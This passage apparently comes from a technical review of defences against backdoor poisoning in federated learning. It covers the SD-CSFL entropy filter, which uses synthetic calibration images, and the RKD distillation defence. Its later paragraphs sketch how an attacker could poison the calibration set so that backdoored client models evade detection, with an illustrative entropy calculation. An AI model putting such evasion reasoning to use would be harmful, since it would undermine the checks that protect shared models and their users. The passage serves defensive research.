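In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, which recommends much of this for training data in general. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, track where data came from, verify it with checksums and hashes, and authenticate changes with digital signatures. These steps show who produced a dataset and whether anyone has altered it since. A dataset generated from a malicious prompt would still have a complete record and a valid signature, so the record has to include the prompt, and someone has to read it.

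### Using generated images to judge clients

Some newer defences rely on generated data themselves. Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, in *SD-CSFL*, presented at the WACV conference in 2026, use synthetic images to identify malicious clients. The server prepares a calibration set with Stable Diffusion, using prompts that ChatGPT refined. The set for CIFAR-10 has 14,523 images, deliberately in exaggerated artistic styles. The images never train the shared model. The server runs each client's model on them and measures how uncertain its predictions are, using the entropy

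$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives class $k$. With ten classes, a model that gives one class 90% and divides the rest equally has an entropy of 0.54, and a model that gives every class 10% has an entropy of 2.30. The server averages this over the calibration images, keeps the clients whose scores lie between the 30th and 70th percentiles, and excludes the others from that round. Alharbi and colleagues argue that a backdoored model is torn between two goals and is therefore less certain about clean images.

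Alharbi and colleagues tested this in a simulated federated system with 30 clients. With two-fifths of the clients malicious, they report catching all the attackers while wrongly excluding 17% of honest clients on moderately non-IID data and 20% on more uneven data. Real calibration images gave slightly better accuracy than synthetic ones. The protection weakened as the share of attackers grew. In the more uneven setting, the attack success rate of A3FL stayed below 20% when a fifth of the clients were malicious, but rose as high as 40% with two-fifths and about 60% with three-fifths.

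The detection figures do not fit the rule as the paper describes it. With 30 clients, the rule excludes 18 in every round, even if every client is honest. If it caught all 12 attackers, it would also exclude six of the 18 honest clients (33%). If backdoored models have high scores, at most nine of the 12 attackers can be above the 70th percentile. The other three would need unusually low scores to be caught. The experiments may have set the thresholds differently.

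Alharbi and colleagues assume that the calibration set is clean and never test a poisoned one. An attacker who controlled both the generator and some clients could use it to hide them. Suppose honest models average 0.5 on every calibration image, while backdoored models average 0.8 on ordinary images but only 0.05 on triggered ones, because the trigger makes them very sure of the target class. If 40% of the calibration images contained the trigger, the backdoored models would average

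$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

and the server could no longer tell them from the honest ones. The numbers are invented, but the weakness follows from averaging over images that the attacker can influence.

If all the clients are honest and the backdoor came from the starting model, the scores can't identify a culprit. They could also do harm if the calibration set contains the same trigger. If training on private data had removed the backdoor from one client's model, that model would be less certain about triggered images than the others, and the server might exclude the client as an outlier. A server that uses this method should at least use different generators for its calibration images and its training data.

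### Distillation as a defence

Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, also aim to stop malicious clients. Their method, RKD, has three stages:

1. The server measures how closely the direction of each client's parameters matches that of the shared model, groups the clients by this similarity, and keeps the group that matches best.
2. It takes the median of every parameter within that group, and averages the models that lie close to the median.
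3. It trains the averaged model to match the selected clients' predictions on unlabelled images.

Alharbi and colleagues simulated 30 clients, of which 20%, 40% or 60% were malicious, and tested five attacks on three image datasets. They report accuracy above 80% and an attack success rate below 17%.

The protection comes from the first two stages. When the researchers kept only distillation, the defence weakened sharply at 40% malicious clients and largely failed at 60%. When they removed only distillation, the ASR stayed low but accuracy fell by about 20%. Distillation restores accuracy that the model loses when clients hold very different data, but it also passes on whatever the selected models have learned.

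The selection is also sensitive to its settings. The smallest group the server will accept starts at six clients and shrinks by one per round until it reaches two. With a fixed minimum of two, the ASR was high, even though the two rules differ only in the first four rounds. Early mistakes seem to matter a great deal, perhaps because the server stops sending the updated model to clients it has excluded. A fixed minimum of 20 also failed in a test with 12 malicious clients. Only 18 clients were honest, so any group of 20 had to include at least two attackers.

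If the starting model is poisoned, the first stage could help the attacker, because the method treats the clients that most resemble the shared model as trustworthy. Those clients may be the ones whose training has changed the poisoned model least, and a client that had largely removed the backdoor could look like an outlier. Alharbi and colleagues did not test this case.

Poisoned distillation images are a smaller threat to RKD than to the system in the IJCNN paper, because RKD's loss doesn't use labels. Images made for the clean-teacher attack might still plant a backdoor, and if the selected models already had one, images containing the trigger would help preserve it. In the RKD experiments, the server had real images for distillation, equal to 16% of the training data, or 8,000 images for CIFAR-10. A server with no real data would have to use synthetic images from a generator instead,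 and screen them first.
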